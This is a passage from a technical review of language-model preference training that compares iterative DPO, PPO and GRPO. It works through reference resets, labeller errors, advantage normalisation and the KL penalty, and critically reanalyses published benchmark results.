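The correction works only while the policy still produces alternatives. If the uncovered response had a probability of 0.999, eight samples would include a different response less than 1% of the time. Long responses almost never repeat word for word, but they can all be versions of the same bad answer. Ranking these versions gives DPO little signal to move the policy away from that answer. Razin and colleagues in effect ran one round of this loop in their safety experiment, with pairs that mostly compared two refusals. They did not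 run a second round, which could have sampled the harmful answers that had become more likely.

Rare responses also receive little correction. Suppose a harmful kind of answer appears once in 10,000 responses. Eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts would contain about 16 examples, and even these affect training only if the labeller ranks them best or worst. The same applies to unusually good answers that the policy seldom writes. Because Dong and colleagues used new prompts in every round, correcting a mistake also depends on the model generalising from one prompt to another.

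### Errors by the labeller

A labeller can misjudge new responses, especially if it has learned only from old ones. Dong and colleagues tested their reward model on RewardBench, a set of comparisons with known answers. It picked the better response in 99% of ordinary chat comparisons, 88% of safety comparisons and 86% of reasoning comparisons, but only 65% of difficult chat comparisons.

Selecting the responses with the highest and lowest scores makes such errors worse. Suppose eight responses are equally good, and the reward model adds an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1 to each score. On average, the top score is 1.42 too high and the bottom score is 1.42 too low. Under Bradley–Terry, a gap of 2.85 implies that the chosen response would win about 95% of the time, even though the two are equally good.

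DPO then records only which response won, not by how much. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, argue that a binary AI preference loses detail that an AI judge could give as a score. In their tests, AI scores agreed with human judgements more often than AI preferences did. PPO uses the score directly, so it can give a small apparent improvement less weight than a large one.

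### What resetting the reference does

Replacing the reference policy after each round weakens the penalty for moving away from the original model. To see by how much, suppose that the reward function $r$ stays fixed and that every round reaches the exact optimum. Each round multiplies the current reference policy by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and normalises the result. After $k$ rounds,

$$\pi_k(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{k-1}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big) \;\propto\; \dots \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{k\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

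This is the policy that a single round would reach with $\beta/k$ in place of $\beta$. In the earlier example, the three responses have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta = 1$, the best response has a probability of 0.53 after one round, 0.80 after two and 0.97 after four. If the reference stays fixed, exact optimisation gives 0.53 after every round.

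Errors in the reward grow in the same way. At $\beta = 0.1$, a score that is 0.1 too high multiplies a response's odds by 2.7 after one round and by 55 after four. An iterative DPO method by Tran and colleagues also resets the reference, and Xiong and colleagues compare it to classic policy-gradient algorithms, which maximise the reward without any KL penalty.

Actual training differs from this calculation in two ways. A round of DPO stops well before the exact optimum, so the reference may move less than the formula implies. Developers may also retrain the reward model between rounds, and the exponent then becomes the sum of the different reward functions divided by $\beta$. Errors that differ between rounds partly cancel in this sum, but errors shared by all the reward models still accumulate.

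A developer can also compensate for the reset by using a larger $\beta$ in each round. With $k\beta$ in place of $\beta$, $k$ exact rounds lead to the same policy as one round at the original setting, but in smaller steps. Xiong and colleagues used smaller steps to improve RSO, which rejects most of its samples when the target policy is far from the current one. If the best response scores 1 above the average and $\beta = 0.1$, RSO accepts only about 0.004% of the samples. With eleven smaller steps, it accepts at least 37% at each step.

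### Four rounds on SafeRLHF

Xu and colleagues tested iterative DPO with resets on the SafeRLHF dataset. The Llama 2 model they had fine-tuned on safe responses generated the first set of samples, and a learned reward model labelled them. The table compares the four rounds with DPO on the dataset's own pairs and with two PPO runs. Lower harm scores are better.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harm score | Safety rate |
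|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the dataset's pairs | −1.62 | −3.50 | 71.8% |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | −3.22 | −5.23 | 86.7% |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | −3.27 | −8.83 | 99.7% |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | −3.26 | −10.21 | 99.9% |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | −2.96 | −11.07 | 99.9% |
| PPO from the Alpaca model | 1.69 | −12.08 | 99.5% |
| PPO after SFT on safe responses | 4.47 | −12.33 | 99.6% |

Iterative DPO matched PPO's safety rate after two rounds, but its helpfulness stayed close to −3, below ordinary DPO's and far below PPO's 1.69. Iterative DPO started from the model fine-tuned on safe responses, so the closer comparison is PPO's 4.47, which is more than seven points higher.

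Under the labelling rule, the more helpful of two safe responses wins, so the rule does not easily explain why helpfulness failed to recover. After the second round, 99.7% of responses were safe, so nearly all new comparisons should have rewarded helpfulness. Yet over the next two rounds, helpfulness rose by only 0.31 while the harm score kept falling. Perhaps the reward model kept scoring the more cautious of two safe responses higher. The policy may also have stopped writing helpful answers, so the labeller had none to choose. Xu and colleagues did not report the refusal rate, which would help to separate these explanations.

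The resets may have contributed to the low helpfulness. Xu and colleagues give $\beta = 0.1$ as their DPO setting, so four exact rounds with the same reward function would correspond to a $\beta$ of 0.025. But their PPO runs could also update the reference gradually, with a moving average, so a moving reference alone does not explain the low helpfulness. The experiment did not include iterative DPO with a fixed reference.

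### Results with a fixed reference

Xiong and colleagues proved a guarantee for iterative preference training that keeps the original reference in every round. Each round uses two policies. The first makes the best use of the labels so far, and the second is chosen to make comparisons between their responses as informative as possible, while staying within a limited KL divergence of the first. If the reward is linear in $d$ features, this method finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best one in about $d\log d$ rounds, using on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons in total (ignoring logarithmic factors and a constant for the range of rewards).

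The guarantee holds even if the initial dataset has poor coverage, because the second policy generates responses that the dataset lacks. It does require labels that follow the true preferences and a reliable measure of uncertainty, which neural networks do not provide. Developers therefore use rough substitutes. Anthropic compared responses from models saved at different points in training, and Meta varied the sampling temperature. Another substitute is to choose the best of several samples.

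Xiong and colleagues used a 13-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators. Offline methods had a fixed set of 77,000 comparisons to learn from. Their hybrid method began with 25,000 of these and obtained another 52,000 labels on fresh samples, for the same total. Xiong and colleagues report that their methods clearly outperformed DPO and RSO. In a larger test, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with their approach won 34.79% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.

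Dong and colleagues compared SFT, offline DPO and iterative DPO on Llama-3-8B. Arena-Hard, in the last column, is a benchmark of difficult chat prompts.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 10.2% | 7.69 | 5.6 |
| Offline DPO | 22.5% | 8.17 | 22.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 31.3% | 8.46 | 29.1 |

Iterative DPO improved every chat measure. On six tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and coding, it stayed within about 1.5 points of offline DPO. Dong and colleagues attribute the abilities these tests measure to earlier training, since the three rounds used only 60,000 prompts, few compared with the earlier training data.

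The comparison doesn't separate the effect of fresh samples from the quality of the labels. The reward model was trained on all the public preference datasets that Dong and colleagues had collected, including data on mathematics, coding and safety, so its labels could reflect a large body of human and AI judgements. A small labeller can also be useful if its data are varied. Dong and colleagues cite Tran and colleagues, whose labeller, with only 0.4 billion parameters, helped a model reach a length-controlled win rate of 26.4% on AlpacaEval 2.

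### Labels for every batch

Guo and colleagues shortened the interval between sampling and training in their 2024 method, online AI feedback (OAIF). According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), in each step the current policy generates two responses to each prompt, a second language model picks the better one, and the training program immediately updates the policy with the DPO loss. The same procedure works with IPO's squared error or with a third preference loss, SLiC.

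With OAIF, the policy has little time to drift before its new responses are labelled. In the three-round recipe, the model can train on thousands of pairs before its latest outputs are scored. Dong and colleagues list OAIF among the online and iterative methods that significantly outperformed their offline versions.

Frequent labeling does not remove errors in the AI judge's preferences, and with only two responses per prompt, the judge has few chances to find a clear contrast. The method of He et al. has an AI judge score responses instead of comparing them, then fine-tunes the policy on its own samples, with more weight on the better ones. They report that it outperformed OAIF and online RLHF on MT-Bench and in comparisons judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

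### Exploration bonuses

Several methods from 2024, including Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO) by Xie and colleagues, change the DPO loss so that the policy explores more. Dong and colleagues explain that these methods add a term based on the likelihood of responses, which makes training favour more optimistic models.

One such term follows from the derivation of DPO. Any policy $\pi$ is optimal for the reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z$. Under that reward, the RLHF objective equals $\beta\log Z$ for $\pi$ itself. For the reference policy, it equals $\beta\log Z + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})]$. The improvement that this reward function promises over the reference policy is therefore

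$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

If two reward functions fit the preference labels equally well, an optimistic learner chooses the one that allows a higher reward. In practice, an optimism bonus in the training objective lowers the log-probability of responses drawn from the reference policy, which shifts probability to other responses.

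This bonus favours the far policy over the near one. Both fit the preference pair equally well, but $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ is 0.17 nats for the near policy and 2.09 for the far one. HyPO's reverse KL penalty favours the near policy instead. In offline training, the bonus would encourage the behaviour that Xu and colleagues warn about. It is useful only if a labeller then evaluates the new responses, so that bad ones lose their probability in the next round.

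### Where the gain comes from

A reward model trained on the same preference pairs as offline DPO adds no new human judgements when it labels new samples, but iterative DPO using those labels can still outperform offline DPO. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) attributes much of this gain to using a separate preference model.

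Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with Pythia models and single-turn conversations from HH-RLHF. A larger "gold" reward model supplied the true preferences and judged the results. They compared the separate model, which they call explicit, with the implicit preference model, which ranks responses by their DPO implicit reward. The explicit model started from the same SFT checkpoint as the DPO policy and was trained on the same labels. For each test prompt, both models picked the best and worst of 2 to 16 newly generated responses. The explicit model was more accurate at every number of candidates.

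They then used each model as the labeller in three rounds of iterative DPO. Each result below is the average of two win rates, one against the SFT model and one against the dataset's chosen responses.

| Training | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% |
| Iterative DPO, implicit labeller | 66.8% |
| Iterative DPO, explicit labeller | 72.7% |

Iterative DPO scored about 3.5 points higher than offline DPO even when an implicit model labelled its samples. Using the explicit labeller instead added another 5.9 points. On this evidence, fresh samples help, but most of the gain depended on the labeller.

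Zhang and colleagues suggest that the explicit reward model does better because it is less flexible. In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, the explicit model uses about 2,000 parameters to turn the final hidden embedding into a score, while the implicit reward depends on the whole output layer, which has about 103 million. In their test with random labels, DPO learned to reproduce almost all of them, while the explicit model did no better than guessing. A policy that can memorise labels this easily may generalise worse even when the labels are correct.

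### Keeping the gain in offline training

Zhang and colleagues' own method, DP3O, uses an explicit preference model without generating new responses. The model estimates the probability $\hat p$ that the chosen response in each existing pair should win. DP3O then trains the policy towards the target

$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p,$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant between 0 and 1, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary DPO. If $\hat p = 0.7$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the target is 0.85. Once the implicit preference model also reaches 85%, DP3O stops pushing the two responses apart. Ordinary DPO would continue towards 100%.

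| Method | Win rate against SFT | Win rate against chosen responses | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 78.6% | 47.9% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 82.7% | 53.2% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 53.0% | 29.5% | – |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 78.0% | 45.7% | – |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 84.3% | 61.1% | 2.67 hours |

Zhang and colleagues describe DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO with 42% less training time. But it averaged 68.0% across the two win rates, compared with 72.7% for iterative DPO, so it closed about half of the gap. With about 2,500 test prompts, the remaining 4.7-point difference is too large to be explained by the choice of prompts. Using DP3O's target inside the iterative loop gave the best result, 74.3%.

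On larger models, the improvement over ordinary DPO was smaller. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 15.1% to 17.6% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 19.3% for Llama-3-8B. Zhang and colleagues took the results for the older methods from an earlier paper, so differences in training may explain some of the improvement.

DP3O retains the DPO loss's original weakness because its target still concerns only the two responses in each pair, so the near and far policies would have equal losses under it too. Its success despite this suggests that some of offline DPO's disadvantage comes from overconfident labels, apart from any effect of probability moving to uncovered responses.

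### Length growth and over-optimisation

Repeated rounds can also amplify a labeller's bias. Dong and colleagues found that their trained model wrote much longer responses than the SFT model, and suspected that the reward model was the cause. For each prompt, they measured the correlation between response length and score. This correlation averaged 0.06 for their own reward model and 0.19 for UltraRM-13B, a widely used alternative.

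Even these weak correlations affect the training pairs. If length and score are roughly normally distributed, the highest-scoring of eight responses will on average be longer than the lowest-scoring by 2.85 standard deviations times the correlation. This is 0.17 standard deviations for the first reward model and 0.54 for the second. DPO then trains the model to write slightly longer responses, and the next round starts from that model. To counter this, Dong and colleagues tested subtracting a multiple of each response's length from its score.

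They also trained a version with a length-controlled win rate of 44.8% on AlpacaEval 2, above the 31.3% of the model they presented. They rejected it because its scores on academic tests dropped significantly. This looks like over-optimisation, which the benchmark's correction for length did not reveal.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of training the labeller on bad data by randomly flipping some of the preference labels. The table shows the average win rate.

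| Training | 30% of labels flipped | 45% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| DP3O | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 40.9% | 19.3% |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 44.2% | 12.8% |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 54.4% | 11.3% |

Iterative DPO still improved in each round and overtook offline DPO when 30% of labels were flipped, but it got worse in each round when 45% were flipped. In the 45% case, the model from the first round won only 24% of comparisons with the SFT model it started from, while offline DPO, trained on the same noisy labels, won 52%. The labeller's errors probably did not cancel out on the policy's own responses, and selecting the responses with the highest and lowest scores may have magnified them. Later rounds then sampled from the damaged policy and used the same faulty labeller.

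## The settings that PPO depends on

Xu and colleagues attribute much of PPO's poor performance on academic benchmarks to the lack of three settings: normalised advantages, large batches, and a reference model that gradually follows the policy. They tested these in a modified version of DeepSpeed-Chat, an open-source RLHF program. PPO made a language model much worse at one set of programming problems when it used none of these settings, and better when it used all three.

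### Advantage normalisation

PPO weights each token's update by its advantage over the value model's prediction. Normalisation shifts and rescales the advantages in a batch so that their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1:

$$\tilde A_i = \frac{\hat A_i - \mu_B}{\sigma_B},$$

where $\mu_B$ and $\sigma_B$ are the mean and standard deviation of the batch's raw advantages.

Suppose a policy writes eight programs of equal length. Two pass every test and earn a reward of 10, and the other six earn 0. If the value model predicts 0 for all of them and the KL penalty is negligible, the raw advantages are also 10 and 0. Normalisation subtracts their mean (2.5) and divides by their standard deviation (4.33), which gives about 1.73 for the correct programs and −0.58 for the failures. PPO then also makes the failures less likely, whereas without normalisation they would contribute nothing to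 the update.

An accurate value model would centre the advantages around zero by itself, so normalisation helps most when the value model is poor, as it often is early in training. The drawback is that even if every response in a batch does better than predicted, normalisation gives the below-average ones negative advantages.

### Large batches

Xu and colleagues used 512 responses per training step by default, split into four mini-batches of 128. Their baseline used 64. PPO estimates the direction of improvement by averaging over sampled responses, and the standard error of an average of $B$ independent samples is proportional to $1/\sqrt{B}$. Going from 64 samples to 512 therefore reduces the standard error by a factor of $\sqrt 8$, or about 2.8.

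The difference is greater when success is rare. If 1% of programs pass, a batch of 64 has a 53% chance of containing no correct program, compared with 0.6% for a batch of 512. Normalisation makes such a batch more harmful. Its advantages differ only because of the KL penalty and errors in the value model, and dividing by their small standard deviation scales this noise up to the size of a normal training signal.

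In a separate test on APPS with CodeLlama-13B, larger batches improved the results at all three difficulty levels. Xu and colleagues warn that a batch of 64 can make the model worse than it was after SFT, citing a score of 33.7% on introductory problems. But they list the same score for the 13B SFT model, so this figure shows no improvement rather than a decline. They do not say whether they kept the number of epochs the same across batch sizes. If they did, the run with a batch of 64 also made eight times as many updates, which could have contributed to the difference.

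### A reference model that follows the policy

The reference model is normally a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes. Xu and colleagues instead updated its weights during training with an exponential moving average:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,\theta_{\text{ref}} + \eta\,\theta,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights and $\eta$ is a small constant. Their reasoning is that the policy changes quickly, and a penalty that ties it to the SFT model can hold it back on difficult tasks. They credit the technique to Ouyang and colleagues.

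Neither the paper nor the documentation for ReaL, the training program that the researchers released, gives a value for $\eta$. ReaL's *Code Architecture* page lists the moving reference as a separate, customised experiment that updates the reference after each training call on the policy. In AReaL, a successor to ReaL, the option is off by default, and setting it to 0 keeps the reference fixed.

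Without the value of $\eta$, it is hard to tell how much the reference still restrained the policy. After 150 updates, the original weights would still make up 86% of the reference at $\eta = 0.001$, but only 22% at $\eta = 0.01$.

With a moving reference, the KL penalty no longer limits the policy's distance from the original model. Suppose the policy's weights move by the same amount in the same direction at every update. The reference eventually trails the policy by about $1/\eta$ updates, which is 100 at $\eta = 0.01$. After 1,000 updates, the penalty reflects only the movement from about the last 100, and it stops growing even as the policy moves further from the original model. Iterative DPO has the same effect when developers reset the reference between rounds, except that the reference moves in larger jumps.

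Letting the reference drift toward the policy weakens the protection that Xu and colleagues' theory attributes to PPO. In the earlier example, the far policy gave the uncovered response a probability of 0.92, compared with 0.10 under the reference. With a fixed reference and $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is about 0.22 each time the policy samples that response. If the reference drifts until it gives the response a probability of 0.80, the penalty falls to 0.014.

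### What each setting added

Xu and colleagues added the settings one at a time, keeping the earlier ones. The dialogue model was Llama 2 7B, scored by the OpenAssistant reward model, and the programming model was CodeLlama-34B. The three APPS columns give pass@5.

| Training | HH-RLHF reward | APPS introductory | APPS interview | APPS competition | CodeContests pass@1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
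| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| Baseline PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| + large batch | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

On code, the settings determine whether PPO improves on the SFT model. Baseline PPO got less than half the SFT model's score on introductory APPS problems, while the full recipe beat the SFT model on every programming measure in the table.

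The three settings hardly matter on dialogue. Baseline PPO had already made 94% of the total improvement over SFT, and its reward of 0.706 was well above DPO's 0.615. Poor settings therefore can't explain why PPO had trailed DPO on dialogue benchmarks, at least for a model like this one.

A likely reason for the contrast is that a reward model gives every response a graded score, while the test cases give 10 or 0, and mostly 0 on hard problems. But the dialogue model was also smaller, and its PPO training lasted 5 epochs instead of 16, so the type of task may not be the only cause.

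Xu and colleagues write that the large batch brought the most significant benefit. In the table, however, normalisation added more in every column, including 20.1 points on introductory APPS problems, compared with 4.2 for the large batch. Their claim fits the table better if they were comparing against the SFT model. Normalisation only returned the introductory score to about the SFT level, and the larger batch then raised it clearly above that.

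The design can't isolate the effect of each setting. Three settings that can each be on or off make eight combinations, and the table covers four. Even without normalisation, a large batch might have prevented much of the baseline's collapse, and normalisation would then have added less if tested after it. The two also interact, since a larger batch gives steadier estimates of the mean and standard deviation that normalisation uses.

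Some of the gains are also small in absolute terms. On CodeContests, the moving reference raised the number of solved problems from 23 to 25, if the reported percentages come from the dataset's 117-problem validation set. They are all whole multiples of 1/117, which fits that reading. Xu and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best validation score, so the same problems would have been used both to choose the model and to test it. The evidence for the moving reference is stronger on APPS, where it added 3.4 points on interview problems, although the paper does not report how much results varied between repeated runs.

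Xu and colleagues also normalised the value model's targets, clipped reward scores at 20, and sampled each token from the 200 most likely ones. These settings could matter too, but the ablation tests none of them separately. According to its configuration manual, ReaL records which tokens the sampling rule excluded and leaves them out when it calculates probabilities under the policy and the reference model, which greatly improves the stability of PPO.

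### How much the KL penalty contributed

Xu and colleagues also varied $\beta$, the weight of the KL penalty. The APPS results are averages for CodeLlama-13B.

| PPO result | $\beta = 0$ | $\beta = 0.05$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF reward | 0.705 | 0.720 | 0.718 | 0.629 |
| APPS pass@5 | 13.0% | 14.1% | 15.1% | 14.9% |

The dialogue score at $\beta = 0.1$ equals the full recipe's, which suggests that these runs used a moving reference.

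Removing the penalty lowered dialogue scores only slightly. This is a limited test, because the scores came from another reward model, which may share some of the training reward model's errors. On APPS, removing the penalty erased nearly all of PPO's improvement over the SFT model, which scored about 12.7%. The penalty may have kept training stable, or preserved the variety that helps a model solve a problem within five attempts. Reward model errors can't explain the drop, because test cases scored the programs.

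### Normalising within groups

Advantage normalisation has since become central to training on mathematics and code. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the AI company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, drops PPO's value model. It samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares them with one another. In the form given by *RL in Name Only?* (2025), the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_{\mathcal G}}{\sigma_{\mathcal G}},$$

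where $r_i$ is its reward, and $\mu_{\mathcal G}$ and $\sigma_{\mathcal G}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.

PPO usually normalises advantages using the mean and standard deviation of the whole batch. Suppose a batch contains eight programs for an easy problem, seven of which are correct, and eight for a hard problem, one of which is correct. If the value model predicts 0 for all of them, batch normalisation gives each correct program an advantage of 1, whichever problem it solves. Normalising within each problem's group instead gives 2.65 to the correct program for the hard problem and only 0.38 to each correct program for the easy one. A good value model would make a similar correction in PPO by predicting a higher reward for the easy problem.

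*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation biases training towards some questions over others. Its alternative, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), still subtracts the group's mean reward but skips the division. *What Broke & Why* (2026) illustrates the bias with a group split 7 to 1, where the small standard deviation inflates the advantages. It adds that GRPO gives the most weight to prompts whose responses nearly all get the same reward.

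That last claim is too strong for a group of eight. The table uses rewards of 10 and 0. "Total weight" is the sum of the absolute advantages in the group, as a percentage of that sum for an even split.

| Correct answers | GRPO advantages (correct, wrong) | GRPO total weight | Dr. GRPO advantages (correct, wrong) | Dr. GRPO total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | 1.00, −1.00 | 100% | 5.00, −5.00 | 100% |
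| 2 of 8 | 1.73, −0.58 | 87% | 7.50, −2.50 | 75% |
| 7 of 8 | 0.38, −2.65 | 66% | 1.25, −8.75 | 44% |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

Dividing by the standard deviation raises the weight of the 7-to-1 group from 44% to 66% of the evenly split group's weight. The GRPO weights are proportional to the standard deviation, and the Dr. GRPO weights are proportional to its square. This fits the argument in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) that the standard deviation determines the size of the update for right-or-wrong rewards.

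The objection barely applies to batch normalisation, the setting that Xu and colleagues recommend. This setting divides every advantage in a batch by the same number, so it doesn't change the balance between prompts within that batch.

DAPO, the third method in Bay and Yearick's title, discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. This matters for batch size because such groups add samples but no information about which answers are better. If 1% of programs pass, about 92% of groups of eight contain no correct program. A batch of 512 programs, or 64 groups, would then include only about five groups useful for training.

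*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* describes a second bias, which comes from dividing each response's loss by its length. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 gets −0.01 per token if it is 100 tokens long, but −0.001 if it is 1,000 tokens long, so training penalises each token of a long wrong answer less. The paper found the same division in several open-source PPO implementations, although it isn't part of PPO's objective. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the effect on GRPO as minor, because correct and incorrect answers usually contribute about equally to each step.

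### Resetting the reference or dropping the penalty

Developers who trained for longer ran into the same problem that led Xu and colleagues to use a moving reference. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the KL term increasingly dominated the loss and the policy's updates shrank. The researchers periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and restarted the optimiser. A later revision of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the same remedy under the name ProRL and states that standard training on checkable tasks stalls after a few hundred steps.

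The RLHF objective has an optimum when the reference model is fixed, so training should stall as the policy approaches it. Stopping there limits over-optimisation when the reward comes from an imperfect reward model, but may only forgo further improvement when it comes from test cases. The case for updating the reference model is therefore stronger for programming than for dialogue.

Zhang and Ba, in *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), compare the moving-average reference to the target network in deep Q-learning, a copy of the model that is updated slowly to keep the training targets steady. They also derive conditions under which training with such a reference is stable, so the choice of $\eta$ affects stability as well as how far the policy can drift.

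The moving reference, however, has not become a standard default. The *TRL documentation* describes an option in Hugging Face's widely used training library that updates the reference model with a moving average, but it is off by default. By contrast, ReaL and AReaL both normalise advantages by default.

Other developers make the penalty very small or remove it. For GRPO, Hugging Face's *Paper Index* lists a penalty coefficient of 0.001, taken from DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason. Xu and colleagues used 0.1, but the two values are not directly comparable because PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward before normalising, while GRPO adds it to the loss. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, methods without the penalty rely on clipping, dynamic sampling and other forms of normalisation to keep training stable.

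Removing the KL penalty can still make training fail. In controlled experiments in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without the penalty collapsed when the reward came only at the end, and its error rose during training. But these models were trained from scratch, and the penalty compared the policy with the version that had generated the latest samples. The result therefore supports limiting how far the policy moves from that recent version, but it doesn't show that the policy has to stay close to an SFT model.

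## Benchmark comparisons of PPO, DPO and iterative DPO

Using their full set of PPO settings, Xu and colleagues compared PPO with DPO and iterative DPO on dialogue, safety and competitive programming. PPO leads on most measures, but some of its leads are too small to be reliable, and a few results favour another method. The results therefore don't fully support the claim in their abstract that PPO surpasses the other methods "in all cases".

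### Dialogue on HH-RLHF

The dialogue test used Llama 2 7B and the HH-RLHF dataset. It also included RRHF and PRO, two earlier methods that train on ranked responses without reinforcement learning. The OpenAssistant reward model scored the responses, and GPT-4 compared each model's responses with the dataset's chosen responses and with those of the SFT model. The last two columns give wins and losses on 100 prompts, and the rest were ties.

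| Method | OpenAssistant reward | Against chosen responses | Against SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | – | – |
| RRHF | 0.523 | 28 / 39 | 29 / 34 |
| PRO | 0.529 | 37 / 37 | 34 / 33 |
| DPO | 0.611 | 55 / 24 | 53 / 16 |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 55 / 27 | 54 / 13 |
| PPO | 0.718 | 57 / 22 | 58 / 13 |

Measured by reward score, DPO achieved 42% of PPO's improvement over SFT, and iterative DPO achieved 78%. The difference was much smaller when GPT-4 compared the models' responses with the chosen responses, with PPO winning only two more comparisons than either version of DPO.

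Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4 and human raters compare PPO directly with competing methods. A sign test measures how easily chance could produce these results. It ignores ties and calculates the probability that a fair coin would split the remaining verdicts at least as unevenly. Researchers conventionally treat a probability below 0.05 as significant.

| Comparison | Judge | PPO wins | Ties | Rival wins | Sign test |
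|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO and DPO | GPT-4 | 42 | 28 | 30 | 0.19 |
| PPO and DPO | Humans | 45 | 26 | 29 | 0.08 |
| PPO and iterative DPO | GPT-4 | 36 | 36 | 28 | 0.38 |
| PPO and iterative DPO | Humans | 38 | 29 | 33 | 0.64 |

None of the four results is statistically significant. For the human ratings, the test assumes a single verdict on each of 100 pairs of responses, but four people rated each pair and the paper does not explain how their ratings were combined.

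With 72 decided prompts, PPO would have needed to beat DPO by 45 to 27 to reach the 0.05 level. If the observed proportions held, a test with about 200 prompts would have been large enough to reach it. DPO's 53 wins and 16 losses against SFT would occur by chance far less than once in a thousand tests. The votes show that DPO improved on SFT, but they can't establish by themselves that PPO improved on DPO. PPO's higher reward score and both judges' preference for it make that more likely.

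### Safety and helpfulness on SafeRLHF

The final SafeRLHF comparison covers two base models with 7 billion parameters. Helpfulness is again measured relative to Beaver, which had a safety rate of 89.6%. Lower harm scores are better.

| Base model | Method | Safety rate | Helpfulness | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | SFT | 46.5% | −2.26 | 0.78 |
| Llama 1 | DPO | 93.1% | −2.70 | −6.38 |
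| Llama 1 | Iterative DPO | 100.0% | −2.79 | −11.86 |
| Llama 1 | PPO | 98.6% | 0.66 | −10.22 |
| Llama 2 | SFT | 52.1% | −2.12 | 0.00 |
| Llama 2 | DPO | 95.8% | −2.86 | −6.82 |
| Llama 2 | Iterative DPO | 99.9% | −2.96 | −11.07 |
| Llama 2 | PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 | −12.08 |

Only PPO made either model more helpful than it was after SFT. But on Llama 1, iterative DPO had a better harm score and a higher safety rate than PPO, which contradicts the claim that PPO wins in all cases.

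The Llama 2 rows for DPO and PPO come from runs on different training data. The DPO row repeats the result of an earlier run that excluded every pair whose two responses had the same safety label, while the PPO row repeats the result of a run on all the pairs.

DPO did better than PPO on all three measures when both were trained on the filtered data. PPO did better on all three when both were trained on every pair, and also when only the pairs with two unsafe responses were removed.

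Trained without those unsafe pairs, DPO scored 2.46 on helpfulness, higher than PPO's 1.69 in the final table. DPO could thus produce either a fairly helpful model or a fairly safe one, depending on its training pairs. The PPO model trained on all the pairs was both helpful and safe, which is stronger evidence for PPO than the helpfulness gap in the final table.

### Programming problems

PPO's largest leads were in programming. The table shows the share of APPS problems that each CodeLlama model solved within five attempts. The averages weight each level by its number of problems.

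| Size | Method | Introductory | Interview | Competition | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | SFT | 30.0% | 7.8% | 2.8% | 11.2% |
| 7B | Iterative DPO | 20.9% | 3.4% | 1.3% | 6.5% |
| 7B | PPO | 29.4% | 7.6% | 2.4% | 10.9% |
| 13B | SFT | 33.7% | 8.7% | 3.6% | 12.7% |
| 13B | Iterative DPO | 33.0% | 8.0% | 2.8% | 12.0% |
| 13B | PPO | 36.4% | 11.5% | 4.6% | 15.1% |
| 34B | SFT | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 14.6% |
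| 34B | Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% | 13.2% |
| 34B | PPO | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 21.5% |

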